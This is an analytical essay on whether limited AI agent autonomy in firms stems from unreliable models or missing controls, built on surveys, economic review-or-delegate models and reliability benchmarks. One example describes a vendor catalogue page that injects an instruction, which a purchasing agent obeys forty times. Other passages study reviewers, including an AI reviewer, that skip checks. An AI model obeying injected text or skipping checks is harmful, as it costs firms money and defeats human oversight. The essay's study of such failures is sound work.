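# What holds back AI agent autonomy in firms: unreliable models or missing controls

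## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Companies now use agents in software development, customer service, finance and many office jobs, but most still have a person oversee them. In a 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals by Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and 63% rarely or never let an agent finish a task without a person stepping in (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*).

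The two main explanations for AI agents' limited autonomy in firms are that models still make too many mistakes to work alone and that firms lack the permissions, monitoring, testing, rollback and liability arrangements that would make mistakes tolerable. If unreliable models are the obstacle, autonomy will spread as models improve, whatever firms do about their internal systems. But if it is missing controls, better models will change little, and firms could hand over more work today by building better systems around the models they already have.

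### A refund agent

Suppose an online retailer gives an agent the job of handling refunds. When a customer reports that a lamp arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, works out the amount and instructs the payment system to pay it. The agent has acted autonomously only if the payment goes through without a clerk approving it first, no matter how much of the other work the agent did. Delegation is the retailer's decision to hand refunds to the agent, with or without that approval step.

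An agent's autonomy depends on what share of its actions take effect without prior approval and how important those actions are. The retailer might let the agent pay refunds under $20 by itself and send the rest to a clerk. If nine in ten refunds are under $20, the agent is highly autonomous by number of refunds but much less so by dollar value.

This partly explains why surveys disagree so badly. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 business decision-makers have AI that either works inside set rules without routine checks or completes a process without a person's approval. The $20 rule would be enough to put a firm's respondent in that group. It would also be enough to put them among the 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers who let AI take actions that would have needed approval a year ago, a figure from Zorz (2026)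 in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*.

Firms report giving agents less autonomy over more consequential actions. HFS Research, working with the services company Genpact, surveyed 545 senior executives and found nearly 80% running agents in assisted or supervised modes, with people keeping the final say over key decisions. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders with Oxford Economics. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 83% used agents for lower-risk internal work, but only 21% let them initiate financial transactions. Retailers may be stricter still. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a small survey of 60 technology executives at large US firms, in which 90% of the retailers gave agents look-up access only, so the agents could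 read an order but not refund it. The claim that autonomy is rare is therefore roughly fair for consequential actions but probably wrong for small ones.

An agent's capability is what it can do at least some of the time, and its reliability is how consistently it does a task correctly across repeated and varied cases. Suppose the refund agent handles a certain kind of complaint correctly nine times in ten, and its failures are independent. It is capable of the task, with a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but its chance of succeeding all five times, which is a measure of reliability, is 59%.

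*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) divides reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether the agent gives the same answer each time it receives the same complaint. Robustness is whether "my lamp is broken" and "the lamp arrived smashed" lead to the same refund, and whether the agent copes when the order database fails to respond. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence separates the refunds it gets right from the ones it gets wrong. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how much damage the agent's mistakes do. The paper treats all four as independent of capability, since a less capable agent can be very reliable within a narrow job.

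Control infrastructure, or controls, is everything around the model that limits or reveals its errors. For the retailer, this means the $20 limit, a separate login that identifies the agent's payments, a log of each step, an alert when refunds jump, the clerk's approval, a way to recover a payment, periodic audits, and an agreement about who bears the loss. Some controls work only if the model follows its instructions. Zorz contrasts these with an allow-list, a short list of the systems and data an agent may use and the actions it may take. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so it holds even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

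Verification means finding out whether a particular output or action was right, which a log alone cannot establish. The retailer's log shows that the agent paid $40 on a given order, but not whether the lamp was broken. One way to verify is human review, in which a clerk checks before the money moves, but its reliability depends on what the clerk can find out.

### The case that models are too unreliable

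While a clerk checks every refund, an agent that is right 90% of the time can still save work, because correcting an occasional mistake takes less time than handling every complaint from scratch. Without the clerk, each mistake becomes a wrong payment. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and no clear pattern to its failures "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". The unpredictability matters as much as the 10% failure rate. If the agent went wrong only on orders in foreign currency, the retailer could send those to a clerk and stop checking the others. When any refund could be wrong, a clerk has to check them all, and much of the saving disappears.

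They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 and found that accuracy improved a lot but overall reliability improved only a little. One of their two tests simulates customer service, including refunds. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, although the newest models broke the rules much less often.

Many people who build agents also blame reliability. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance (reliability, robustness and the ability to scale) as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Users and managers have similar worries. 82% of Stack Overflow's respondents were concerned about the accuracy of what agents told them, and 55% of leaders in EY's survey put reliability or judgment among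 their top three barriers.

On this explanation, firms require the clerk's approval because agents are unreliable. They already let ordinary payment software move money unattended because it does the same thing every time, and they would let agents do so too if agents were as consistent.

### The case that controls are missing

Retailers let new clerks pay refunds, even though they make mistakes, because the cost of those mistakes is limited. A clerk cannot approve more than a set amount, a supervisor checks a sample, the accounts show who paid what, and insurance covers the largest losses. A retailer can limit the cost of an agent's mistakes in the same way, without changing the model. A $20 limit caps the loss on any one refund, and a daily limit caps the total. If missing controls are holding agents back, there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models could already handle more autonomy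 than firms give them.

*The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), by the technology advisory firm Forrester, clearly states the view that the technology has arrived but companies are not yet ready for it. Forrester describes a "trust tax" on firms, which must log every autonomous action and be able to defend it to an auditor, and says this currently costs too much.

Companies that sell or help build controls tend to agree. The monitoring company Dynatrace says organizations have plenty of ideas for agents but are struggling with control. Caylent, a cloud consultancy, found that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change live systems autonomously under specific conditions. According to RCPmag's *enterprise ai agents move into production* (2026), 83% of Caylent's respondents also rated stronger guardrails at least as highly as model intelligence when asked what would speed up adoption.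 The 98% figure doesn't clearly favor the controls explanation, because "specific conditions" is vague enough that a manager who wants a nearly perfect agent first could also answer yes.

EY's numbers partly support this explanation. Only 6% of organizations had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, so full controls are scarce. But 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 62% of the respondents in Zorz's article agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. A good many firms therefore go ahead without the controls, although this explanation predicts that lacking them would hold firms back.

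### Two other candidates

The obstacle may be verification, because nobody can cheaply tell which outputs are wrong. To check whether the lamp really arrived broken, the retailer would have to ask for photographs, call the courier and perhaps take the lamp back, which is hardly worth it for $40. A better log would not solve this, and neither would a better model, because the retailer could not see that the decisions had improved. Pan and colleagues interviewed a team with this problem. Its agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, and the team learns of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

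The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu build a theory on this in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). In their model the cost of automating a task falls quickly while the cost of having people check the result does not. They do not conclude that firms will hold back, however. They expect economic pressure to push firms into deploying agents unchecked, so that hidden risks pile up. That makes verification a better explanation of reckless autonomy than of rare autonomy, unless firms are more cautious than the model supposes. (A related model, in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), leaves room for both, with small changes in ability tipping a worker between no delegation, checked delegation and unchecked delegation.)

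The difficulty also varies by task. In *Agentic Verification*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) agrees that checking has become the bottleneck in programming, but points out that agents can write and run the tests themselves, so checking takes little effort. Checking is harder for something like a broken lamp, because nobody can write such a test for it.

The obstacles may also be more ordinary. The agent may cost too much, the order records may be disorganized, the payment system may be too old for an agent to connect to, or the retailer may get only forty refund requests a week, which one clerk can easily handle. Forrester reports that uncertainty about return on investment keeps many projects in the pilot stage. HFS Research found that 37% of firms were layering agents onto existing workflows, while only one in five were redesigning the work for autonomy. Cost seems to be becoming less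 of an obstacle, as 38% of Stack Overflow's respondents cited it, down from 53% a year earlier.

Obstacles of this kind better explain why a firm has no agent than why a firm with an agent won't let it make payments. Old systems are the exception. In five of the twenty cases that Pan and colleagues studied, fitting the agent into older systems and their security rules limited what it could do, and a clerk may be making the payments only because the agent has no way to.

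### Why the two main answers run together

Suppose the retailer buys an evaluation tool that runs the agent through 500 past complaints and scores the results. The score measures reliability, but the retailer bought the tool as a control, to prevent any version of the agent that scores below a pass mark from going live. If the retailer then stops requiring the clerk's approval, it could correctly credit either the agent's reliability or the new control.

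VentureBeat's surveys of its readers and panel members in July and August 2026 fit either explanation. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among respondents whose organizations run autonomous agents, the share that let automated evaluations alone clear some changes to live systems, or were building toward it, fell from 75% to 56%. Over the same month, use of OpenAI's evaluation tools among respondents rose from 31% to 59%. Among those whose organizations test before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers. The tools may be showing firms how unreliable the models are, or the tests may be poor controls. Each month also drew on a separate, self-selected group (140 people in August), so the fall may partly reflect who answered.

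Survey categories have the same problem. The research firm Gartner (2025) polled 360 IT application leaders and found that 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. Gartner described the main barrier as a lack of trust in vendors to provide security, governance and "hallucination protection" (hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact). This answer combines a fault in the model with gaps in the controls. Similarly, a manager who selects "governance concerns" may actually be worried about model errors, such as an agent paying the wrong people.

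"Reliability" is nearly as ambiguous. The builders Pan and colleagues interviewed mostly got reliable behavior by restricting the agent with read-only access, fixed sequences of steps, and wrapper software between the agent and the live system. If the retailer adds a line of code that rejects any refund larger than the order, it will issue fewer wrong refunds with the same model. Whether the retailer now has a more reliable agent or a better control depends on whether that code counts as part of the agent.

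Reliability and controls can also substitute for each other. If one refund in fifty is wrong and a wrong refund costs $50, the average loss is $1 per refund. A model that makes half as many errors would cut the average loss to 50 cents, and so would a control that recovers half of the wrong payments. A firm whose losses are just above what it can tolerate could get below that limit either way, so both explanations are correct for that firm.

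### The overnight test

A thought experiment separates the two explanations better than survey questions do. Suppose models improved overnight but the tools did not. The retailer's agent goes from one wrong refund in fifty to one in five thousand, but it has the same permissions and the same patchy logs, and still nobody answers for the loss. Then suppose the model makes as many errors as before, but the retailer has a complete set of limits, logs, alerts and rollback. In each case, would the retailer still require the clerk's approval?

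| If the obstacle is | Models improve, tools do not | Tools improve, models do not |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable models | The retailer drops the approval step once it notices the difference | The approval step stays, with better records of the agent's mistakes |
| Missing controls | The approval step stays, because nobody can defend an unreviewed payment to an auditor | The retailer drops the approval step, at least for refunds it can cap or recover |
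| Costly verification | The approval step stays, because the retailer cannot tell that the agent has improved | The approval step stays unless the new tools make checking itself cheap |
| Ordinary obstacles | Little changes | Little changes |

The words "once it notices" matter because a retailer with no evaluation tools might need months to find out that its agent had become a hundred times more accurate. To an outsider, that delay would look like evidence for missing controls, so a fair test has to give the firm time to notice. Vendors also tend to improve models and tools together, so the closest real cases are a firm that upgrades its model but leaves its permissions alone, or one that adds logging around an unchanged model.

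The answer may also differ from one action to another. The retailer might need only a spending cap before it lets the agent pay $20 refunds. It might want a far better model before it lets the agent settle a $20,000 dispute with a supplier, because logs and alerts would not recover the money.

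## Economic models of when a firm lets an agent act alone

Whether an agent should act alone depends on the cost of checking its actions and the cost of leaving them unchecked. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of this choice. The models differ in who makes the choice and who bears the loss, and these differences largely determine whether a model predicts too little autonomy or too much.

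### The review-or-delegate rule

The simplest rule is to skip review when the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is less than the cost of reviewing. Suppose one refund in fifty is wrong, a wrong refund costs a retailer $50, and a clerk's check costs $2. The average loss without review is $1 per refund, so the check isn't worth paying for. If one refund in ten were wrong, the average loss would be $5 and the check would pay for itself. The check breaks even at an error rate of 4%.

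For the $20,000 supplier dispute, suppose a manager's review costs $200 and a wrong settlement loses the whole sum. Review is then worth its cost if the agent is wrong more than 1% of the time. An agent with a 2% error rate should therefore pay refunds by itself but settle disputes only with approval. EY's survey found a similar pattern, with many agents doing low-risk work and few moving money. Firms following this rule could produce that pattern without any unusual shortage of controls.

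The rule assumes that the clerk catches everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads fields from financial documents, drops that assumption. If 1% of refunds are still wrong after the clerk's check, each review costs $2 plus an average of 50 cents in remaining losses, and the break-even error rate rises from 4% to 5%. The paper also shows why one confidence threshold rarely suits every action. A rule that sends anything below 95% confidence to a clerk would waste checks on $5 refunds and let some $20,000 settlements through without the review they need.

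All of this requires an error probability for each action. If an agent's stated confidence doesn't predict its mistakes (the predictability problem that Rabanser and colleagues describe), the retailer knows only its average error rate and must treat all refunds of the same size alike.

### How much autonomy pays when errors spread

An agent can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a manufacturer's purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and buys from that vendor forty times, at 20% above the market price, before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order. The limit on each order doesn't prevent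 the loss, because every order is within it.

They put this into a formula. Let a be the agent's autonomy, measured as the share of its actions that nobody reviews. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, before any spreading. The number β (beta) measures how much errors spread when more actions go unreviewed. The expected cost per action is:

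(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

The term (1 − a)c is the cost of the reviews, and the rest is harm. With β = 1.5, an agent that nobody reviews does 2.5 times as much harm per action as one that rarely acts alone.

To find the cheapest level of autonomy, consider what happens when the firm leaves slightly more unreviewed. It saves review costs at the rate c and adds harm at the rate h + 2βah. The saving stays the same as autonomy rises, but the added harm grows, so costs are lowest where the two are equal:

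best a = (c − h) / (2βh)

The firm should review every action if the formula gives a value below 0, and none if the value is above 1. Without spreading (β = 0), the formula reduces to the simple rule of reviewing all actions or none.

Here are three cases with β = 1.5:

| Case | Review cost c | Harm h | Best autonomy | Total cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
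| Harm halves | 1 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Review cost then halves too | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

At the starting point, the agent should act alone on about one action in twelve. Halving h, the expected harm per unreviewed action, raises that to one in two, although total harm goes up because so many more actions go unreviewed. Since h is the error rate multiplied by the loss, halving the model's error rate has the same effect as adding a rollback tool that recovers half of the money. Under this formula, low autonomy therefore shows that harm is high relative to the cost of review, but not whether unreliable models or missing controls are holding firms back.

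In this model, some controls raise autonomy and others lower it. Spending caps, rollback and other limits on damage raise it, but tools that make review cheaper, such as a screen that puts the customer's photograph next to the order and the refund policy, lower it. Cheaper review cuts the retailer's costs in the third case from 0.85 to 0.50, with clerks checking nearly everything.

There is an exception, because the formula applies only if the retailer already uses the agent. Suppose it costs 0.7 for a clerk to handle a refund. In the first two cases, the agent costs more than the clerk, so the retailer is better off without it. In the third, the agent costs less, so the retailer adopts it. For this retailer, cheaper review increases delegation, and autonomy rises from 0 to 0.08.

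The book's discussion of its formula contains two mistakes. It gives a best autonomy of 0.78 for an agent whose harm is a third of the review cost, but a third gives 0.67, and 0.78 matches a ratio of 0.3. It also says that full autonomy doesn't pay when errors spread, but by its own formula it does once h falls to c/(1 + 2β), which is a quarter of the review cost when β = 1.5. The retailer at the starting point would have to cut harm by about 69% to drop the approval step entirely. It would easily meet that threshold in the overnight test, where the model's error rate falls a hundredfold.

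Darapaneni and colleagues add two limits that can override the formula. First, the law requires a person for some actions, whatever the cost. Their example is a decision with legal effect on an individual, under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation. Second, a firm may have too few reviewers. If 1,000 refund requests arrive each day and the clerks can check 300, the retailer must leave 700 unchecked, hire more clerks or make customers wait. The legal limit pushes autonomy below the lowest-cost level, while a shortage of reviewers can push it above that level.

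They also suggest keeping spending on controls below about a third of the expected harm, a ceiling they borrow from research on information security. But the cheapest policy under their own formula exceeds that ceiling. At the starting point, review costs 0.92 per action, or 46% of the 2.0 of harm that an unreviewed agent would do. The ceiling is probably best ignored until somebody shows that it applies to agents.

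A single value of a also treats every action alike, whereas a firm would choose which actions to review. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) has a related formula that treats each decision separately. A decision costs a little if the agent takes it and more if a person does, and each wrong decision the agent takes alone adds a penalty. The total depends on how often each kind of decision comes up. The retailer might let the agent look up orders thousands of times a day but send every exception to the refund policy to a clerk.

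### When reviewers miss errors

The autonomy formula optimistically assumes perfect review, so that every action a person checks costs c and does no harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person who checks only what an agent produces cannot reliably catch its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a set of three user studies, people missed small but important errors when they read the usual long display of an agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

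Worse reviewers justify more autonomy, because the firm pays the same for a review that catches fewer errors. If the clerk misses a share m of the errors, a reviewed action costs c + mh instead of c, and the best autonomy becomes (c − (1 − m)h) / (2βh), ignoring any spread of the errors that slip through. At the starting point, a clerk who misses a quarter of the errors raises the best autonomy from 0.08 to 0.17, and one who misses half raises it to 0.25.

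The redesigned display lowered c and left m roughly unchanged. A firm that adopted it would have reason to review more actions, but each review would catch no more than before, and the added confidence could lead managers to think that each review catches more.

### The worker who decides whether to check

In practice, the clerk decides how carefully to check the AI's work, though the discussion so far has treated review as the firm's decision. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who chooses the probability of handing a task to the AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. More effort catches more of the AI's errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes by hand whatever they catch. The worker weighs the benefit of getting the task right against their own effort.

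For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with how much they delegate, so it is best to delegate everything or nothing, except in exact ties. This leaves three ways of working: doing the task by hand, delegating and checking, or delegating without checking. Two workers with almost the same abilities can work in completely different ways.

The paper's illustrative numbers show how this goes wrong. The worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI gets it right 65% of the time. The worker values success 14 points more than failure, so delegating without checking loses the worker an average of 1.4 points through extra failures but saves the effort of doing the task. Checking isn't worthwhile for workers who are poor at spotting the AI's errors. Such a worker will delegate the task unchecked if doing it would take them 1.5 points of effort, but will do it by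 hand if it would take 1.3.

The employer has more at stake than the worker because success is worth 26 points to it and only 30% of the worker's effort counts against its payoff. When the worker with the 1.5-point task delegates, the worker gains 0.1 points and the employer loses 2.15.

A better AI can make this worse. Suppose its success rate rises from 65% to 70%. A worker who delegates now loses only 0.7 points from extra failures, so the worker with the 1.3-point task delegates too. The success rate on that task falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer is 0.91 points worse off than with the weaker AI.

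For the retailer, then, a better model could lead clerks to stop reading the refunds they approve. The records would still show a person approving every payment, and a manager answering a survey would truthfully report full human review. In practice, the agent would have gained autonomy that no one at the firm had decided to give it.

The sharp jumps depend partly on the straight-line payoff. When the paper adds a cost that rises with the amount delegated, some workers delegate only part of their tasks, although others still delegate too much. Tight time limits and overestimating the AI both lead more workers to delegate without checking. Rewarding workers for checking has the opposite effect, but only if the employer can see that they checked, so a log of what the clerk opened and how long the clerk spent on each refund would be a useful control.

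The evidence behind the model is thin. The paper fits it to one clinician reading chest X-rays, who got 45% of 38 cases fully right alone and 39% with the AI's help. The AI alone got 37%. The paper infers from these scores that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But that estimate rests on a single X-ray, because the clinician got 15 cases right with the AI's help and the AI alone got 14. The paper presents the exercise only as an illustration of how to apply the model.

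*Counting the Bandages* (2026) did find sudden switching in AI reviewers. A Claude model checked AI-written financial briefs and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Almost every review checked either nothing or everything, and the switch came near the point where a full check would take as much time as skipping it was expected to lose, according to the instructions. At an error rate of 5%, a full check would take 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30, and 54% of the reviews checked every line. Partial checks would have had some value here, so all-or-nothing checking wasn't the best policy. The experiment doesn't directly show how people behave, but it does suggest that replacing a human reviewer with software may not stop reviews from being skipped.

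### Cheap automation and costly verification

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies the same conflict of interest to whole firms. Catalini, Hui and Wu give each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so doubling computing power halves it. The cost to verify is the checker's wage times the time it takes for the truth to become known, divided by the checker's experience, so more computing power does not reduce it.

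A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the human wage. It verifies the result only if verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend. A refund that the retailer can confirm in a minute meets both conditions and falls into what the paper calls the "safe industrial zone". If the agent is cheap but verification costs too much, the firm uses the agent anyway, and the task falls into the "runaway risk zone". As computing gets cheaper, firms automate more tasks, but verifying the results may still cost too much.

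Verification may get more expensive. Junior employees learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that agents now take over, so firms may train fewer people who can check the agents later. Experienced checkers work faster, but if their pay rises faster than their speed, each check costs more. Their corrections also become training data, which makes the next task cheaper to automate.

The model predicts so much unchecked autonomy because in it a firm deploys the agent whenever that is cheaper than using a person, and the harm from errors affects only how much checking the firm pays for. In the autonomy formula, by contrast, a firm reviews everything when the harm from errors is high.

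The two models can be combined by specifying who bears the harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu assume that firms pay for only part of the damage and leave the rest to customers and everyone else. If a retailer at the starting point of the autonomy formula bears only half of the harm, it acts as if h were 0.4 and raises autonomy from 0.08 to 0.50, although its agent is no more reliable and its controls are no better. Liability rules would therefore affect autonomy as much as technology does, and making firms pay for more of the damage would lead them to review more.

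The verification formula probably exaggerates the cost of checking many office tasks, because it multiplies the wage by the whole delay before an error comes to light. If a bad supplier contract takes a year to go wrong, the formula puts the cost of verifying it at a year's wages (adjusted for experience), even if a lawyer could read it in an afternoon. The paper's justification is that somebody remains responsible for the outcome throughout that year, which is reasonable for venture capital investments, one of its examples.

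### Does checking still depend on human time?

The theory holds only if verification remains limited by human time, which is no longer true in some fields. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but the program can check a thousand pages as easily as ten. Software tests also automate checking, although passing them shows only that the software handles the cases someone thought to test.

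*Some Simple Economics of AGI* allows for such cases, listing mathematical proofs and protein folding as areas where checking is easy. It also counts any check a machine can perform, such as a software test, as part of the automated work, so human verification is only the checking that machines can't do. This makes the premise hard to refute, because the premise no longer covers a check once a machine can perform it. It is still unclear how much checking is left for humans and whether that amount is growing.

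Much of a refund claim can't be checked by a program. It can check that the payment matches the order and the policy, but not whether the item was broken, because the retailer's own records don't show that. Once the retailer has a photograph or a damage report, though, an AI system can read it as well as a clerk can. The lasting cost may therefore be collecting evidence, and human attention may matter less than it does in the theory.

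The paper's main objection to AI checkers is that they share the agent's blind spots. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that Catalini thinks such arrangements create a false sense of confidence. Shared blind spots can make a checker much less useful. If the refund agent gets one refund in fifty wrong and an independent checker misses a tenth of those errors, one refund in 500 is still wrong. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent and misses four-fifths of the errors, about one in sixty is wrong. But the paper assumes a large penalty for shared errors without measuring it, and the penalty should shrink when the checker uses a different model or sees different evidence.

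In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer fixed the wrong figure in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed the error. It missed errors when it didn't look up such a line, which suggests that shared blind spots weren't the cause, at least for this easy kind of checking. However, the reviewer had reliable accounts to compare against, and shared blind spots matter most when no such reference exists.

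The same paper also compared better checking with a better model in a small test on 20 sets of documents. Anthropic's smaller Haiku model wrote drafts for an AI reviewer to check, while the larger Sonnet model worked alone. No errors got through either way, but Haiku with review cost 2.2 times as much as Sonnet alone and took about three times as long.

Cheaper review lowers autonomy when the reviewer is a person, but may not when the reviewer is software. If software checks every refund and no clerk approves any, the autonomy formula counts all the refunds as reviewed, even though the agents are autonomous in the ordinary sense of the word. A firm will probably keep its clerks in the process if it makes them faster, but may remove them if it builds a good enough automatic checker.

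### The numbers nobody has measured

Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated the harm per unreviewed action, or how strongly errors spread, for agents in real use. Their value of β = 1.5 is illustrative, and lowering it to 0.5 would raise the best level of autonomy at the starting point from 0.08 to 0.25. Catalini, Hui and Wu reason from the shapes of their two cost curves without estimating either. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* considers a single clinician, so it provides little evidence about firms.

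In the formula's terms, a firm has a deployment overhang when it gives its agents less autonomy than the level that minimizes its costs. Without knowing h, β and c, an outsider cannot tell whether a firm that gives its agents little autonomy has an overhang or has weighed the costs correctly.

A retailer could estimate h by letting a random sample of refunds through unreviewed and investigating them afterwards. Repeating this with larger shares unreviewed would give a rough value for β. But the retailer has to establish whether each lamp was really broken, so it is hardest to work out how much autonomy to allow for the refunds that are hardest to verify.

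## What tests of agents show about reliability

The economic models require an error rate for each kind of action, and testing the agent is the most direct way to measure it. Scoring is easy because the test's builder already knows the right answers. But most tests report only average accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right in one attempt, and two agents with the same average can need very different amounts of human review.

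### Repeated trials

Suppose the retailer tests two refund agents on 100 kinds of complaint. Agent A always gets the same 90 kinds right and the same ten wrong. Agent B has a 90% chance of getting a complaint of any kind right. Both average 90%, but only with A could the retailer check just the ten kinds it gets wrong.

Running each task several times reveals the difference. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. With five attempts, A still scores 90% but B scores only 59%. The similar-looking pass@k measures capability instead, counting a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can run five attempts and keep one that works, but the retailer needs pass^k because every attempt is a payment.

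Real agents fall between A and B. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, runs each of its software tasks six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would pass all six on fewer than 2% of tasks. So most of its failures came from particular tasks it could not do, which a firm might learn to recognize.

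Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, turning off the models' built-in randomness where they could. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0.36 if four of the five succeed. Consistency was low for all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

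However, a model that always fails also scores 1 on this measure. If a model's success rate on every task rises from 20% to 80%, its consistency stays at 0.36, even though it makes a quarter as many errors and its pass^5 rises from 0.03% to 33%. The paper finds only a small improvement in reliability partly because its measure excludes accuracy. A retailer that pays for each wrong refund would still benefit from the fall in errors.

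Most of the models performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the same request. This second weakness is more worrying for a refund agent, because customers describe a broken lamp in many different ways.

### How small errors add up

A refund takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing without one is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 95% of five-step tasks without a mistake, but only 37% of 100-step tasks. To raise that 37% to 99%, it would have to get 99.99% of steps right.

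Many business processes have too few steps for compounding errors to matter much. *The Stochastic Gap* analyzes 251,734 purchases from a multinational company's records. The median purchase had five recorded events, the 99th percentile had 24, and the longest had 990. If each event counts as a step, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 24 steps without a mistake 79% of the time, and 990 steps almost never. The company could leave typical purchases to the agent and give the long ones to staff, although it can't always tell in advance which ones will be long.

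The independence assumption is often too pessimistic, because an agent may notice a mistake and fix it. Errors also tend to concentrate in a few difficult steps. Suppose 90 of the 100 steps go right 99.9% of the time and the other ten go right 91% of the time. The average is still 99% per step, and the agent working alone completes 36% of tasks. If a person who makes no mistakes handles the ten difficult steps, the completion rate rises to 91%.

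### From a 50% time horizon to 99%

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. It is not how long an agent can run by itself, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest horizon among public models at 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

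A firm that wants to run an agent unsupervised needs to know how long a task the agent can complete 99% of the time. METR doesn't report this, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants the figure has to extrapolate from existing data.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest curve. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person, which is compounding with minutes in place of steps. If H is the 50% time horizon and t is the length of the task, then:

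success = 2^(−t/H)

A task as long as the horizon succeeds half the time, and one twice as long succeeds a quarter of the time. Solving for the length of task that an agent completes with probability p gives:

t = H × log₂(1/p)

The agent can reach 99% success on tasks up to about 1.45% as long as its horizon, because log₂(1/0.99) is about 0.0145. With a horizon of 27 hours, that is about 23 minutes.

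Even the early data didn't fit this well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that models reached 80% success only on tasks about a fifth as long as their 50% horizon. The formula predicts about a third. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepts that the constant failure rate is probably wrong. A more flexible formula adds a number k:

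success = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

With k = 1 this is the original formula, and with k below 1 the failure rate per minute falls as tasks get longer. Every model in the analysis had a k below 1, typically about 0.6. Here is what the two versions imply for a 27-hour horizon, assuming that 0.6 also holds for METR's new tasks:

| Success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
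| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

One likely reason for the falling rate is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Hard short tasks lower an agent's success on short tasks, and easy long ones raise its success on long tasks. The GPT-5 results fit this explanation, since the model always completed some tasks and never completed others of similar length.

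The 1.4-minute figure is also uncertain. METR fits an S-shaped curve, success = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls. Ord reports that this curve fits slightly better than the formula with k, but gives a task length for 99% success that is about twenty times as long. At that ratio, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 99% success on tasks of nearly half an hour.

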